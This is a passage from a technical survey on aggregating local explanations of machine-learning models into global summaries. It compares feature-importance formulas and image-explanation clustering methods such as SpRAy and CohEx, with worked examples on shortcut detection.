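A simpler baseline also did well on a census dataset where the task is to predict income. A single linear model fitted to the whole network matched the network's outputs on new people better than the full set of local explanations did. The linear model covered only about 60% of the inputs used for fitting, so the local explanations were more complete on those inputs. Still, a developer should try one simple global surrogate before building a summary from hundreds of local ones.

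A summary with high input coverage can also omit the finding that a developer is looking for. Suppose five surrogates describe 980 of 1,000 inputs, and a sixth would describe the other 20, where the model uses a shortcut. A summary limited to five surrogates would have 98% input coverage but omit the shortcut. Submodular pick would be more likely to include it if the shortcut involves words that appear in no other explanation, because new words raise feature coverage even when they are rare. The inputs that no selected surrogate describes well are therefore worth checking separately, and a developer can find them from the matrix of errors.

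ExplainReduce also gives no readable description of where each surrogate applies. GLocalX's rules and GLEAMS's regions include this information, but a reader given five linear models knows only that each one fits some of the inputs. For a new input, the researchers find the most similar input in the original data and use its surrogate. The distance measure is therefore part of the summary, because it determines which surrogate is used. For photographs, the distance between raw pixels would be a poor guide to whether two pictures both contain snow.

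## Combining explanations into one importance score per feature

A feature ranking is an even shorter summary than a few chosen explanations. It gives each feature one score, computed from all the explanations, and lists the features in order. Submodular pick computes such scores only to choose which explanations to show, but many developers read the ranking itself. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten machine-learning developers, and all ten used such rankings somewhere in their work. Several formulas for the score are in use, and they can put the same features in opposite orders.

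### The main formulas

Let W_ij now be the signed attribution of feature j in explanation i, and let A_ij be its absolute value. There are n explained inputs, and feature j has a non-zero attribution in n_j of them.

| Score | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Root-sum | √( sum of A_ij over all inputs ) | Features that occur more often matter more |
| Mean absolute | ( sum of A_ij ) / n | Same as for root-sum |
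| Mean over occurrences | ( sum of A_ij ) / n_j | A feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs |
| Signed mean | size of ( sum of W_ij ) / n | A feature that pushes in both directions matters less |
| Entropy-weighted | root-sum × a factor from 0 to 1 | An important feature matters mainly for one class |

The root-sum score comes from Ribeiro and colleagues. In *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019) proposed replacing it with either the mean over occurrences or the entropy-weighted score.

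The entropy-weighted score starts with a separate root-sum for each class, using only the inputs that the model put in that class. Dividing these by their total gives shares p_c that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares,

H_j = − sum over classes c of p_c × log(p_c),

is zero if all of a feature's importance falls in one class, and highest if it is spread evenly. The factor is

1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min),

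where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature.

All five formulas also assume that a weight of 0.1 means the same in every explanation. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that this is doubtful for LIME, because the size of a weight depends on how many features the explanation contains and on the probability the explanation has to reproduce.

### "The" against "Posting"

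In this invented example, a newsgroup classifier labels 50 posts "atheism" and 50 "Christianity". LIME explains the classifier's output for the label "atheism" on all 100 posts, so a positive weight always counts towards atheism. "The" has a weight of 0.02 in every post. "Posting" has a weight of 0.40 in four posts, all labelled "atheism". "God" has a weight of +0.30 in half the posts and −0.30 in the other half, depending on the words around it.

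| Score | "the" | "Posting" | "God" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root-sum | 1.41 | 1.26 | 5.48 |
| Mean absolute | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.300 |
| Mean over occurrences | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Signed mean | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0 |
| Entropy-weighted | 0 | 1.26 | 0 |

The root-sum score ranks "the" above "Posting", although "Posting" has twenty times the effect on any post that contains it. The sums are 2.0 for "the" and 1.6 for "Posting", which would have to occur in six posts to overtake "the". Taking square roots doesn't change the order of the sums, and neither does dividing them by 100, so the mean absolute score always gives the same ranking as the root-sum score and has the same bias towards common words.

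The mean over occurrences removes this bias but introduces the opposite one, toward rare words. A word that occurred in a single post with a weight of 0.41 would rank above "Posting", even if that weight were mostly sampling noise.

"God" has a large effect on every post, but the signed mean gives it a score of zero because its positive and negative weights cancel. The signed mean also needs attributions for one fixed label. If LIME explained each post's predicted label instead, a word that always favoured Christianity would get positive weights in the posts labelled "Christianity" and negative weights in the rest. These would cancel even though the word always pushed the classifier in the same direction. Every feature's Shapley values average exactly zero if the features are independent and the background data come from the same population as the explained inputs.

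The entropy-weighted score also gives "God" a zero, but for a different reason. The word has the same total weight in both classes, so its entropy is as high as possible. A zero is reasonable for someone who wants to know which words are typical of one class, but a developer who read only this ranking would miss the word with the largest total effect.

The conflict between "the" and "Posting" arises because words can be absent from a text. In a table of loan applicants, every applicant has an age and an income, so n_j usually equals n and the mean absolute score equals the mean over occurrences.

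### Deleting words in order of rank

To compare the scores, van der Linden and colleagues deleted words from documents in order of global rank and measured how much the model's output changed. One model labelled sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews as positive or negative, using a dataset of 3,000 sentences, and was 85% accurate. The other sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 groups and was about 75% accurate.

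They ranked all words by each score, using LIME explanations of the test documents. From each document they then deleted the highest-ranked word it contained, then the next highest, up to 20 words per sentence and 50 per post. The result after K deletions is

1/(K + 1) × sum over k from 0 to K of the average drop after k deletions,

where the drop is the fall in the probability of the label that the model originally predicted. An early drop counts in every later term, so the measure rewards rankings that put the most influential words first.

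Deleting words in order of their root-sum score did only slightly better than deleting them in random order. For the first few deletions it did no better, which suggests that the top-scoring words were mostly ones like "the". The mean absolute score produces the same ranking, so it would have done equally badly. The mean over occurrences and the entropy-weighted score both did clearly better on both tasks. The paper gives these results as curves, without a table of values.

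The mean over occurrences did slightly better on the reviews, while the entropy-weighted score did better on the newsgroups, by a larger margin. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that the number of classes explains this. A word that matters for one newsgroup out of 20 gets low weights in posts from the others, which lowers its mean. They also plotted the ten top words for each of eight newsgroups. The root-sum score gave several groups the same common words and punctuation marks, while the entropy-weighted score gave all eight distinctive words.

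### The opposite result with anchors

A later comparison, *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023), reached the opposite conclusion about the mean over occurrences. It combined anchors instead of LIME weights. A word is an anchor for a document if the classifier nearly always gives the document the same label when that word stays and a language model replaces other words at random. Because each occurrence of a word either is an anchor or is not, the root-sum score is the square root of the number of times the word is an anchor, and the mean over occurrences is the share of its occurrences that are anchors.

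They used four datasets of tweets and product reviews and took the 20 highest-ranked words for each class. The mean over occurrences did worse than all the other scores they proposed or took from earlier work, including the root-sum score.

The two studies used different explanations and models, but a difference between their tests could cause the reversal by itself. In the 2019 test, every document lost the same number of its own highest-ranked words. Mor and colleagues deleted only the words on the list of 20, so a document that contained none of them was unchanged.

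The 100 invented posts show the effect. Consider only "the" and "Posting", and suppose that deleting a word changes the output by exactly its weight:

| Ranking | One word deleted from every post | Only the top word deleted, where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| "the" first | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| "Posting" first | 0.035 | 0.016 |

When "Posting" is ranked first, the 2019 test deletes "Posting" from four posts and "the" from the other 96, for an average change of 0.035. The later test deletes nothing from those 96 posts, so it favours words that matter across the whole collection, which the mean absolute score measures, while the 2019 test favours a good order of words within each document. Neither result shows that one score is better in general.

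Mor and colleagues also proposed a new score. It treats a detected anchor as real with probability α and as an error otherwise, and estimates how often each word would occur among real anchors. With their setting of α = 0.5, the estimate before a final adjustment that keeps the order is

2 × (the word's share of all anchors) − (its share of all non-anchors).

For example, with invented shares, "the" might make up 4% of the anchors and 6% of the non-anchors, which gives a score of 0.02. "Great" might make up 3% of the anchors and 0.5% of the non-anchors, which gives 0.055. A word that occurred only once, as an anchor, would score close to zero. Simple counting would instead rank "the" first, and taking the mean over occurrences would rank the word that occurred once first.

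In the deletion test, the new score's curve was the steepest at first, but the root-sum and entropy-weighted scores did about as well overall. The scores differed more clearly in their word lists. For one class of toy reviews, the root-sum list began with "not", "but", "it" and "the", while the list from the mean over occurrences included "narrower", "tipping" and "expanding". The new score's list included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste".

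They then wrote short sentences containing top-ranked words and added them to documents with the opposite label. Adding "It is just a small item" to toy reviews lowered the classifier's accuracy by 60%, compared with 8% for "It is just a usual item". This is more direct evidence that a word matters than its rank is, though they wrote the eight sentences by hand.

The study also examined computing time. The released anchor software took almost two days to process 10,000 documents, and better code cut that to a little over an hour. Further shortcuts made the computation up to 30 times faster. These included considering 50 candidate replacements per word instead of 500, and skipping words that could no longer reach the top 20. About 80% of the top words stayed the same. Because the score combines thousands of anchors, each one can be less certain.

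### Weighting by share of the explanation

Ahern, Noack and colleagues (2020), in *NormLime*, addressed the problem that weights from different explanations may not be comparable. Their score, NormLIME, is a mean over occurrences in which each weight also counts in proportion to its share of its own explanation:

S_j = average over explanations containing j of [ A_ij × A_ij / (sum of all weights in explanation i, ignoring signs) ].

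In an explanation whose weights add up to 1, "Posting" would contribute 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 and "the" 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004. The ratio between them grows from 20 to 400, so NormLIME separates strong features from weak ones more sharply than a plain mean does.

NormLIME was tested on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99% accuracy. The digit images are all 28 by 28 pixels, with the digits similarly placed, so a pixel can serve as a feature across images, which isn't true of superpixels in ordinary photographs. People recruited online, all with graduate degrees, saw four importance maps for a digit and chose the one that best highlighted the pixels distinguishing that digit from the other nine. In 83 completed surveys, NormLIME received 939 votes, LIME received 438, and two methods based on the network's gradients received 151 and 132.

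The margin is large, but the vote, like the GLIME ratings, measured how well each map matched people's own idea of the answer, not what the network relied on.

The second test removed the lowest-ranked features, retrained the network and measured the loss of accuracy. Removing half the pixels did not reduce accuracy when NormLIME or SHAP ranked them. Beyond 60%, SHAP and LIME did better than NormLIME. NormLIME's advantage was clearer when the features were values from inside the network. Removing 80% of them did not reduce accuracy under its ranking, but reduced it by 0.3 percentage points under LIME's. Because the network was retrained, this test measures which features are useful for recognising digits, and these may not be the features the original network relied on.

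The LIME score that NormLIME beat differs from the one that did little better than random in 2019. Ahern and colleagues give LIME's score as the root of the summed squares of the weights, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues sum the weights themselves. In the invented example, using the squares would reverse the order, with 0.80 for "Posting" and 0.20 for "the".

Another approach is to weight explanations by how well they fit. Zokaitytė's master's thesis, *Agreguoto LIME pritaikymo globaliam klasifikavimo modelių paaiškinamumui tyrimas* (2025), weighted each LIME explanation by the R² of its surrogate. This brought the global scores closer to the known coefficients of logistic regression models and made them more stable. The thesis also tested a method that estimated the distribution of each feature's weights instead of taking a mean. It ranked the features most accurately (a rank correlation of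 0.91) but did worse on other measures. However, weighting by fit reduces the influence of inputs on which linear surrogates fit badly, and the model may be doing something unusual on those inputs.

### What an average leaves out

The mean absolute score is the default global ranking in the SHAP software, and researchers still use it routinely. For example, *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) uses it on held-out samples to rank the features of drug-carrying particles. Okeson and colleagues compared it with three other statistics of the same SHAP values:

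- the range, or the highest value minus the lowest
- the typical range, from the 5th to the 95th percentile
- the share of inputs for which the feature is among the three with the largest attributions.

One model used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. Capital gains ranked third by mean absolute score, at 0.73, while weekly working hours scored 0.43. But capital gains were among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for working hours. Very large attributions for a minority of people had raised the average for capital gains. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute score but second by range, because a few cases were extreme.

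The other model predicted the risk of death from health survey data. Red and white blood cell counts both had a wide range, but only the white count had a wide typical range, so the red count probably mattered mainly for outliers. The typical range can also miss the effect of a rare word. "Posting" occurs in 4% of the invented posts, so both percentiles fall on posts without it and its typical range is zero.

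In a second study, seven of the ten developers explained what one of the models had learned, first with the usual ranking and then with all four. Five investigated features on which the rankings disagreed, or said they would. One of them noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is hardly possible in a living person and suggests missing or mistyped values. As the researchers had hoped, the developers also became less sure that they understood the model. Several worried about the extra time. The study did not measure whether their descriptions became more accurate, and everyone saw the single ranking first.

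An average can also be right when the explanations behind it are wrong. In Amoukou and Brunel's model, which switches between two pairs of inputs, Shapley values give an input too little credit when the model uses it and too much when it does not. These errors balance out over all samples, so the mean absolute Shapley value of each of the four inputs is correct. But the ranking still doesn't show that the model never uses all four at once.

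### Direction and zero scores

A high mean absolute score shows that a feature matters, but not whether more of it raises or lowers the output. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove in *φ-Table* that a feature can have the highest importance and no overall direction. In the plant model from the first section, for example, water has a mean absolute Shapley value of 0.25, although the best-fitting line is flat.

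Their remedy is to select the features with the highest mean absolute SHAP values, fit one linear surrogate to the model's outputs using only those features, and list the coefficients beside the importance scores in a table. The table also includes confidence intervals, the surrogate's fidelity, and how much the coefficients vary when the inputs are resampled. For the plant model the fidelity would be zero, so a reader would know not to rely on the coefficient.

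Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use the signed mean and the mean absolute score together to decide which parts of long recordings a model needs. They keep only features that rank highly on both. On artificial data with 20 informative channels and 20 useless ones, their best version kept 19 informative channels and no useless ones. With a different replacement for missing values, it kept only four informative channels, so the outcome depended heavily on the quality of the local explanations. Because the two scores were tested together, the results do not show what either contributes. The rule would discard "God" from the 100 posts, which may be acceptable for shrinking a dataset but not for describing a model.

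Low scores are also easy to misread. A feature with no weight in one explanation may matter in others, so *InstaSHAP* (2025) recommends checking whether its Shapley values vary across the inputs. This check can fail too. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function that depends on a feature whose SHAP value is zero at every real data point. SHAP fills in absent features from other rows, which creates combinations that never occur in the data. The function's values at those combinations can cancel the feature's effect. They chose the function to make this happen, so the example shows only that the failure is possible.

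They also prove that shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores restores a guarantee. If the model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε, then some function that ignores that feature matches the model on that data with an average squared error below d²ε. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. Always outputting 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25, so the bound is only informative if ε is below 0.0025 for 10 features and 0.000025 for 100.

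### Choosing a score

All the scores so far measure effects on the model's output, whether or not the output is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes SAGE, which also uses Shapley values but divides the model's predictive performance among its features, so it needs true labels. For a pure snow detector, SAGE would credit snow with all the performance on the original training photographs, where every wolf stands on snow. In a collection where half the wolves and half the huskies stand on snow, it would give snow no positive credit. Snow determines the model's output in both collections, so the mean absolute score would be the same in both, as it should be for a description of the model.

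| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| Which features change the outputs most over the whole collection? | Mean absolute, or root-sum for the same order |
| Which features have a strong effect when they occur? | Mean over occurrences, with a minimum number of occurrences |
| Which features are typical of one class? | Entropy-weighted |
| Does a feature push the output in one direction overall? | Signed mean for a fixed label, or a surrogate's coefficient |
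| For how many inputs is a feature among the main reasons? | Frequency in the top three |
| Does a feature have an extreme effect on any input? | Range |
| How much does a feature contribute to the model's performance? | SAGE |

Someone looking for a shortcut usually needs the first two rows together, because a shortcut can have a small effect on every input or a large effect on a few. The mean absolute score is the share of inputs in which a feature occurs multiplied by its mean absolute score in those inputs. For "the" this is 100% × 0.02 = 0.020, and for "Posting" it is 4% × 0.40 = 0.016. Printing both factors instead of the product takes one more column, but lets a reader see that "Posting" nearly determines the prediction for the few posts that contain it.

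## Summarising explanations of images by concept and by cluster

Features can be ranked across explanations only if they mean the same thing in each one. The word "Posting" does, but a numbered superpixel does not, so researchers summarise explanations of images in other ways. They either describe image regions with concepts that many photographs share, such as "snow", or compare whole relevance maps and group similar ones.

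### Which regions are comparable

Position alone is enough for centred handwritten digits, as in the NormLIME tests, and *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares heatmaps of such digits directly.

The position of objects varies in ordinary photographs, but some shortcuts stay in one place. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC, a public collection of photographs with 20 kinds of object. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small local patterns statistically and applies a linear classifier to the result. The other was a deep neural network already trained on the much larger ImageNet collection. When they averaged the relevance maps for "boat", the Fisher vector classifier's average was strongest along the bottom of the picture, because it was responding to water. It classified a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

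PASCAL VOC also comes with a box around each object, which gives every photograph the same two regions, the object and its surroundings. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the boxes to calculate

μ = (average relevance per pixel outside the box) / (average relevance per pixel inside the box),

counting only pixels with positive relevance. A value above 1 means that the surroundings count for more, pixel for pixel. The network had much lower values than the Fisher vector classifier for most classes. The exceptions were mainly furniture, such as chairs and sofas, which often appear together, so the network had learned to treat one as evidence for another. The ratio can show that a classifier depends on backgrounds, but it can't distinguish snow from grass.

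A richer set of concepts can come from the network itself, as Ghorbani, Wexler and colleagues proposed in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019). Their method cuts photographs of one class into patches of several sizes, passes each patch through the network, and groups patches that produce similar internal values. Patches of snow from many photographs could form one group. The method scores how strongly the class depends on each group, and a person looks at the patches in each group and names the group.

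### Formulas over named objects

Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, start from photographs in which people have already outlined and named the objects. Their method blurs the whole picture and then reveals objects to see which ones are enough for the network's answer. A set of objects S is sufficient for class y if

f_y(x_S) ≥ 0.95 × f_y(x),

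where f_y(x) is the network's score for y on the full photograph and f_y(x_S) is its score when only the objects in S are visible. The set is minimal if no smaller set within it is also sufficient. The local explanation lists all the minimal sets, joined by "or".

For example, suppose a photograph shows a bed, a wall and a lamp, and the network's "bedroom" score is 10. The scores below are invented:

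| Visible objects | Score | At least 9.5? |
|---|---|---|
| bed | 9.6 | yes |
| wall | 5.0 | no |
| lamp | 4.0 | no |
| wall and lamp | 9.7 | yes |

The explanation is "bed, or wall and lamp". A LIME explanation would give each object one weight, which would not show that the wall and the lamp are sufficient only together.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the method starts with single objects and extends only the three highest-scoring sets that are not yet sufficient, one object at a time. For a photograph with ten objects, searching sets of up to three objects takes at most 61 queries (10 + 27 + 24), compared with the 1,000 typical for LIME. Most of the minimal sets it found had about three objects. The search can miss some minimal sets, but Vasu and colleagues prove that it finds all of them if it extends enough sets at each step and if revealing an object never lowers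 the score.

The global explanation of a class combines the local ones. A greedy algorithm repeatedly picks the minimal set that explains the most photographs not yet explained. For "bedroom", these were the sets that explained at least 3% of the photographs:

| Sufficient objects | Share of bedroom photographs |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| wall and bed | 25% |
| wall and background | 7% |
| wall and sofa | 5% |
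| wall | 4% |
| wall, floor and bed | 3% |

The table lists reasons and how often each occurred, and a reader should not apply it as a rule to new photographs. In a logical rule, "bed" would make "wall and bed" redundant, but the table includes both because the bed alone was not enough in a quarter of the photographs. Someone looking for shortcuts could start with the rows without a bed. In 4% of the photographs, for example, a wall alone kept at least 95% of the "bedroom" score, even though other rooms have walls too.

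For the classes "bedroom" and "street", 20 such sets reached an input coverage of about 85% on photographs that the method had not used to choose the sets.

### How faithful the formulas are

The same set of objects can appear in the explanations of several classes. To describe all classes at once, Vasu and colleagues also build an ordered list of rules, such as "window, table and chair: dining room". The first rule that fits a photograph decides its label. They tested both kinds of summary on ADE20K, a collection of scenes from which they kept the ten most common types, and on Pascal-Parts, which has labels for parts of objects. VGG-19 is a convolutional network and ViT-B is a vision transformer:

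| Photographs | Network | Rule list gives the network's label | Score left after removing the explanation's objects | Score left when only one minimal set is visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | VGG-19 | 73.5% | 11% | 99% |
| ADE20K | ViT-B | 75.7% | 31% | 103% |
| Pascal-Parts | VGG-19 | 50.3% | 22% | 96% |
| Pascal-Parts | ViT-B | 53.5% | 34% | 96% |

The last column is weak evidence because the method only accepts sets that keep at least 95% of the score. The column before it is more informative. The transformer kept about a third of its score after losing every object in the explanation, so it must also have been responding to something else. The 103% is a reason for caution about the proof, because it means revealing the remaining objects lowered the score on average.

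Vasu and colleagues describe the 75.7% for ADE20K as the share of photographs on which the list matches the transformer. That share is already the list's fidelity and needs no adjustment, but they divide it by the transformer's own accuracy of about 90% and say that the list explains about 85% of the transformer's behaviour. On Pascal-Parts, the list matched the networks only about half the time.

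The formulas also mention only objects that are present, which can mislead. Suppose the classifier is a pure snow detector. For a husky on grass, any visible object (the dog, the grass or a tree) is sufficient by itself, because none of them is snow. The dog is the only object that appears in every husky photograph, so the greedy algorithm picks it, and the summary becomes "husky: dog, 100%". The summary for the other class would be "wolf: snow, 100%", which reveals the shortcut, provided that somebody labelled the snow as an object and the classifier doesn't mistake blurred snow for snow. It is therefore safer to compare the formulas for all classes before drawing conclusions about one.

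### Clustering whole relevance maps

Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, doesn't need named objects. Lapuschkin and colleagues developed it to group the relevance maps that layer-wise relevance propagation produces:

1. Compute a relevance map for every photograph of a class.
2. Shrink each map to a grid of 20 by 20 cells by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Build a similarity graph by linking each map to the k maps most like it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps.
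4. Divide the graph into clusters, using its eigenvalues to judge how many there are.
5. Show a person examples from each cluster.

The eigenvalues come from a matrix called the graph Laplacian,

L = D − W,

where W_ij is 1 if maps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise, and D lists each map's number of links along its diagonal. If v assigns a number v_i to each map, then

vᵀLv = sum over all links of (v_i − v_j)².

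This sum is zero only if the two ends of every link have the same number. Groups with no links between them can each have a different number, so L has as many zero eigenvalues as there are separate groups.

Groups of real maps usually have a few links between them, which turns some of the zeros into small positive values. Users therefore look for a run of small eigenvalues followed by a jump, called an eigengap. In this invented example, map A is linked to B, and C is linked to D:

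| Link between B and C | Eigenvalues | Number of clusters |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0, 0, 2, 2 | two |
| weak (0.1) | 0, 0.10, 2, 2.10 | two |
| full (1) | 0, 0.59, 2, 3.41 | unclear |

Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which allows comparisons between classes with different numbers of photographs. They could then rank all 20 classes by their second eigenvalue and start with the lowest, where separate clusters were most likely.

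The graph also limits how small a separate cluster can be. Each map is linked to the k maps most similar to it, so a group of k or fewer maps must have links to maps outside the group. With 500 maps, k is about 6, so a strategy that the classifier uses on six or fewer photographs can't form a completely separate cluster.

### Four strategies for "horse"

The two PASCAL VOC classifiers recognised horses almost equally well, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. But the network's relevance maps highlighted horses and riders, while some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted a bottom corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag there, a line of text from the website they came from. Researchers had used the collection as a benchmark for years, apparently without noticing the tags.

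Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Removing the tag hardly affected the network.

They call this use of a shortcut to get right answers "Clever Hans behaviour", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

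The researchers first found the tag by looking at individual maps. SpRAy then found it again among the Fisher vector classifier's maps, where the eigenvalues jumped after the third and fourth values. The four clusters corresponded to these strategies:

- recognising a horse and rider
- recognising the source tag in upright photographs
- recognising hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding
- recognising the source tag in wide photographs.

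The tag probably produced two clusters because it falls in different cells when upright and wide photographs are shrunk to the same square grid. The number of clusters can therefore differ from the number of learned concepts.

The largest gap came after the first eigenvalue for both the photographs themselves and the network's maps, which indicates a single cluster in each case. This is good evidence that the tag clusters reflected how the Fisher vector classifier worked, not just similarities between photographs. Someone still had to look at the clusters and recognise the tag, so Lapuschkin and colleagues are more accurate when they call SpRAy semi-automated than when they write that it summarises the strategies "without any human interaction".

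Both classifiers recognised horses more often in photographs with hurdles, but relevance maps showed that only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles as a shortcut. The network was responding to the horses, which the photographers had often caught from the front in mid-jump.

SpRAy is less useful when a classifier relies on the same shortcut for a whole class. The Fisher vector classifier recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain sky around them, and the eigenvalues gave little sign of this. Similarly, every "wolf" map from the husky classifier might highlight snow and fall into one cluster. The largest cluster therefore needs checking too, even if it looks like the normal case.

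### The padding in aeroplane photographs

SpRAy's most impressive result was finding a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they looked through the network's maps for all 20 classes. The network accepts only square images, so they had padded the photographs by repeating the edge pixels. Aeroplane photographs often have plain blue sky at the top and bottom, and the padding extended it in smooth bands. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster contained maps that highlighted these bands.

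To check this, Lapuschkin and colleagues made the photographs square in other ways. On average, every alternative lowered the network's score for "aeroplane" on aeroplane photographs. Random noise lowered it most and sky-blue padding least, with mirrored edges, cropping and a random plain colour in between. On photographs of other things, plain padding of a suitable colour led to higher "aeroplane" scores than mirroring, cropping or noise. Padding also had a stronger effect at the top and bottom than at the sides.

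These tests show that the padding influenced the network, but most of the relevance was on the aeroplanes. The ratio of outside to inside relevance, μ, was low for this class, so it would not have raised suspicion. The network also recognised aeroplanes, so "padding detector" would be a poor description of it.

### A test with known shortcuts

Later work found SpRAy much less reliable on rare shortcuts. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested it on networks whose likely shortcut they knew in advance:

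| Dataset | Intended concept | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial images) | brightness of a small square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smile | opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | blond hair | gender |
| Camelyon17 | cancer in a tissue sample | colour tint that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | growth stage of an ovarian follicle | size of the follicle |

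They left Follicles unchanged and made two versions of each of the others, with 1,000 images per version. In the symmetric version, the shortcut predicted the label for 98% of the images in each class, so only ten images per class broke the pattern. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut feature's two values were equally common in one class, and only ten images in the other class had the rarer value.

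The networks learned the shortcuts, but this was mostly not visible in ordinary validation. On the symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly but only 51.1% of a balanced test set.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to find the rare images. Their percentages convert to the following counts:

| Dataset | Images SpRAy put in the rare groups | Correct |
|---|---|---|
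| Squares, symmetric | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 9 | 9 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | no usable clusters | |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | no usable clusters | |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 11 in one class, no usable clusters in the other | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | 92 and 145 | 70 and 92 |

SpRAy was consistently accurate only on the Squares, where the shortcut was simple and covered most of the image. It failed completely on gender, which depends on many smaller features, such as hair, make-up and chin shape. The poor result for the watermark is more surprising, because the source tag was also a small mark in a corner. But only some images had the source tag, while every CelebA Smiling image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. The tag also appeared in a fifth of the horse photographs,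 compared with 2% for the rare images in these tests.

Even to get these results, Delzer and Bender had to draw the clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots, because standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups. They also tried maps from different layers of the network. An intermediate layer worked best for the Squares, and one of the last layers usually worked best for the other datasets. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results. But ten rare images is a very hard test, and SpRAy may do better on larger datasets.

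### Using the clusters to correct a network

Many methods for removing a shortcut need labels showing which images contain it, and Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply these labels. One such method, RR-ClArC, finds a direction in the network's internal values that corresponds to the shortcut and retrains the network to be less sensitive to it. Another method, CFKD, doesn't need shortcut labels. It alters images until the network changes its answer, asks a teacher for the correct classes, and retrains the network on images it got wrong.

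The table shows the average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut on the five dataset versions where SpRAy produced labels for both classes:

| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC, true labels | RR-ClArC, SpRAy labels | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 94.5% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 68.7% | 57.0% | 79.6% |
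| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 75.1% | 75.8% | 75.4% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 79.8% | 68.8% | 83.9% |

Using inaccurate labels to correct a network can be worse than not correcting it. On Follicles, RR-ClArC improved the network with the true labels but made it less accurate with SpRAy's. The higher score with SpRAy labels on the symmetric Squares is probably due to chance, because the validation set used to choose the best version of the network had only two images in each rare group.

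When the methods that needed true labels were given them, CFKD had the highest average in six of the nine dataset versions. But its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which gave CFKD information that the other methods didn't have. In practice, a human expert would have to act as the teacher.

### Cohort explanations

A cohort explanation describes a group of inputs that are similar to each other and have similar explanations. SpRAy only compares the explanations. CohEx, the method of Meng and colleagues, also places each input in the cohort with the nearest centre, so that every cohort occupies its own region of the input space. It looks for the number of cohorts k and the centres that minimise

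(average squared distance between a local explanation and its cohort's average) + λ × √max((k − k*)/n, 0),

where n is the number of inputs, k* is the number of cohorts the user expects, and λ sets the penalty for exceeding it. If k* is 1 and λ is large, the result is one global explanation. If k* equals n, every input can keep its own.

LIME and SHAP can query the model on inputs outside a cohort, so the model's behaviour on those inputs can affect the cohort's explanation. CohEx therefore recalculates each local explanation using only the cohort's members, regroups the inputs, and repeats until the result stops improving. In an artificial example, a model predicted disease from age and family history. CohEx was the only method tested that found a group of patients for whom family history mattered more.

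For a model that predicts bicycle rentals, the average squared distance was 0.32 for CohEx, 0.48 for a version of CohEx that did not recalculate the explanations, and 1.16 for REPID, a method that divides the inputs with a decision tree. For handwritten digits, it was 1.31 for CohEx and 1.33 for the best version of REPID, a difference far smaller than the variation in CohEx's results.

Recalculating the explanations can also hide a shortcut. Suppose a cohort contains only photographs with snow. If SHAP replaces absent features with values from the same cohort, it replaces snow with snow, so the output doesn't change and snow gets an attribution of zero. This zero is correct in the sense that snow doesn't distinguish the members from each other, but a developer could take it to mean that the classifier doesn't use snow.

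CohEx requires the members of a cohort to be similar, which is also awkward for photographs. The photographs with a source tag had similar relevance maps, but they didn't form a separate group when Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the photographs instead of the maps. A method that requires similar pixels could scatter the tagged photographs across several cohorts. Meng and colleagues did not test CohEx on ordinary photographs.

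### How many clusters, and which are real

SpRAy uses the eigengap to estimate the number of clusters, while CohEx requires the user to supply an expected number. For the object formulas, a developer can keep adding sets until input coverage levels off. None of these methods gives a single correct number. If the eigenvalues rise steadily, the maps may have no clear clusters, and forcing them into four groups would create distinctions that the classifier doesn't make.

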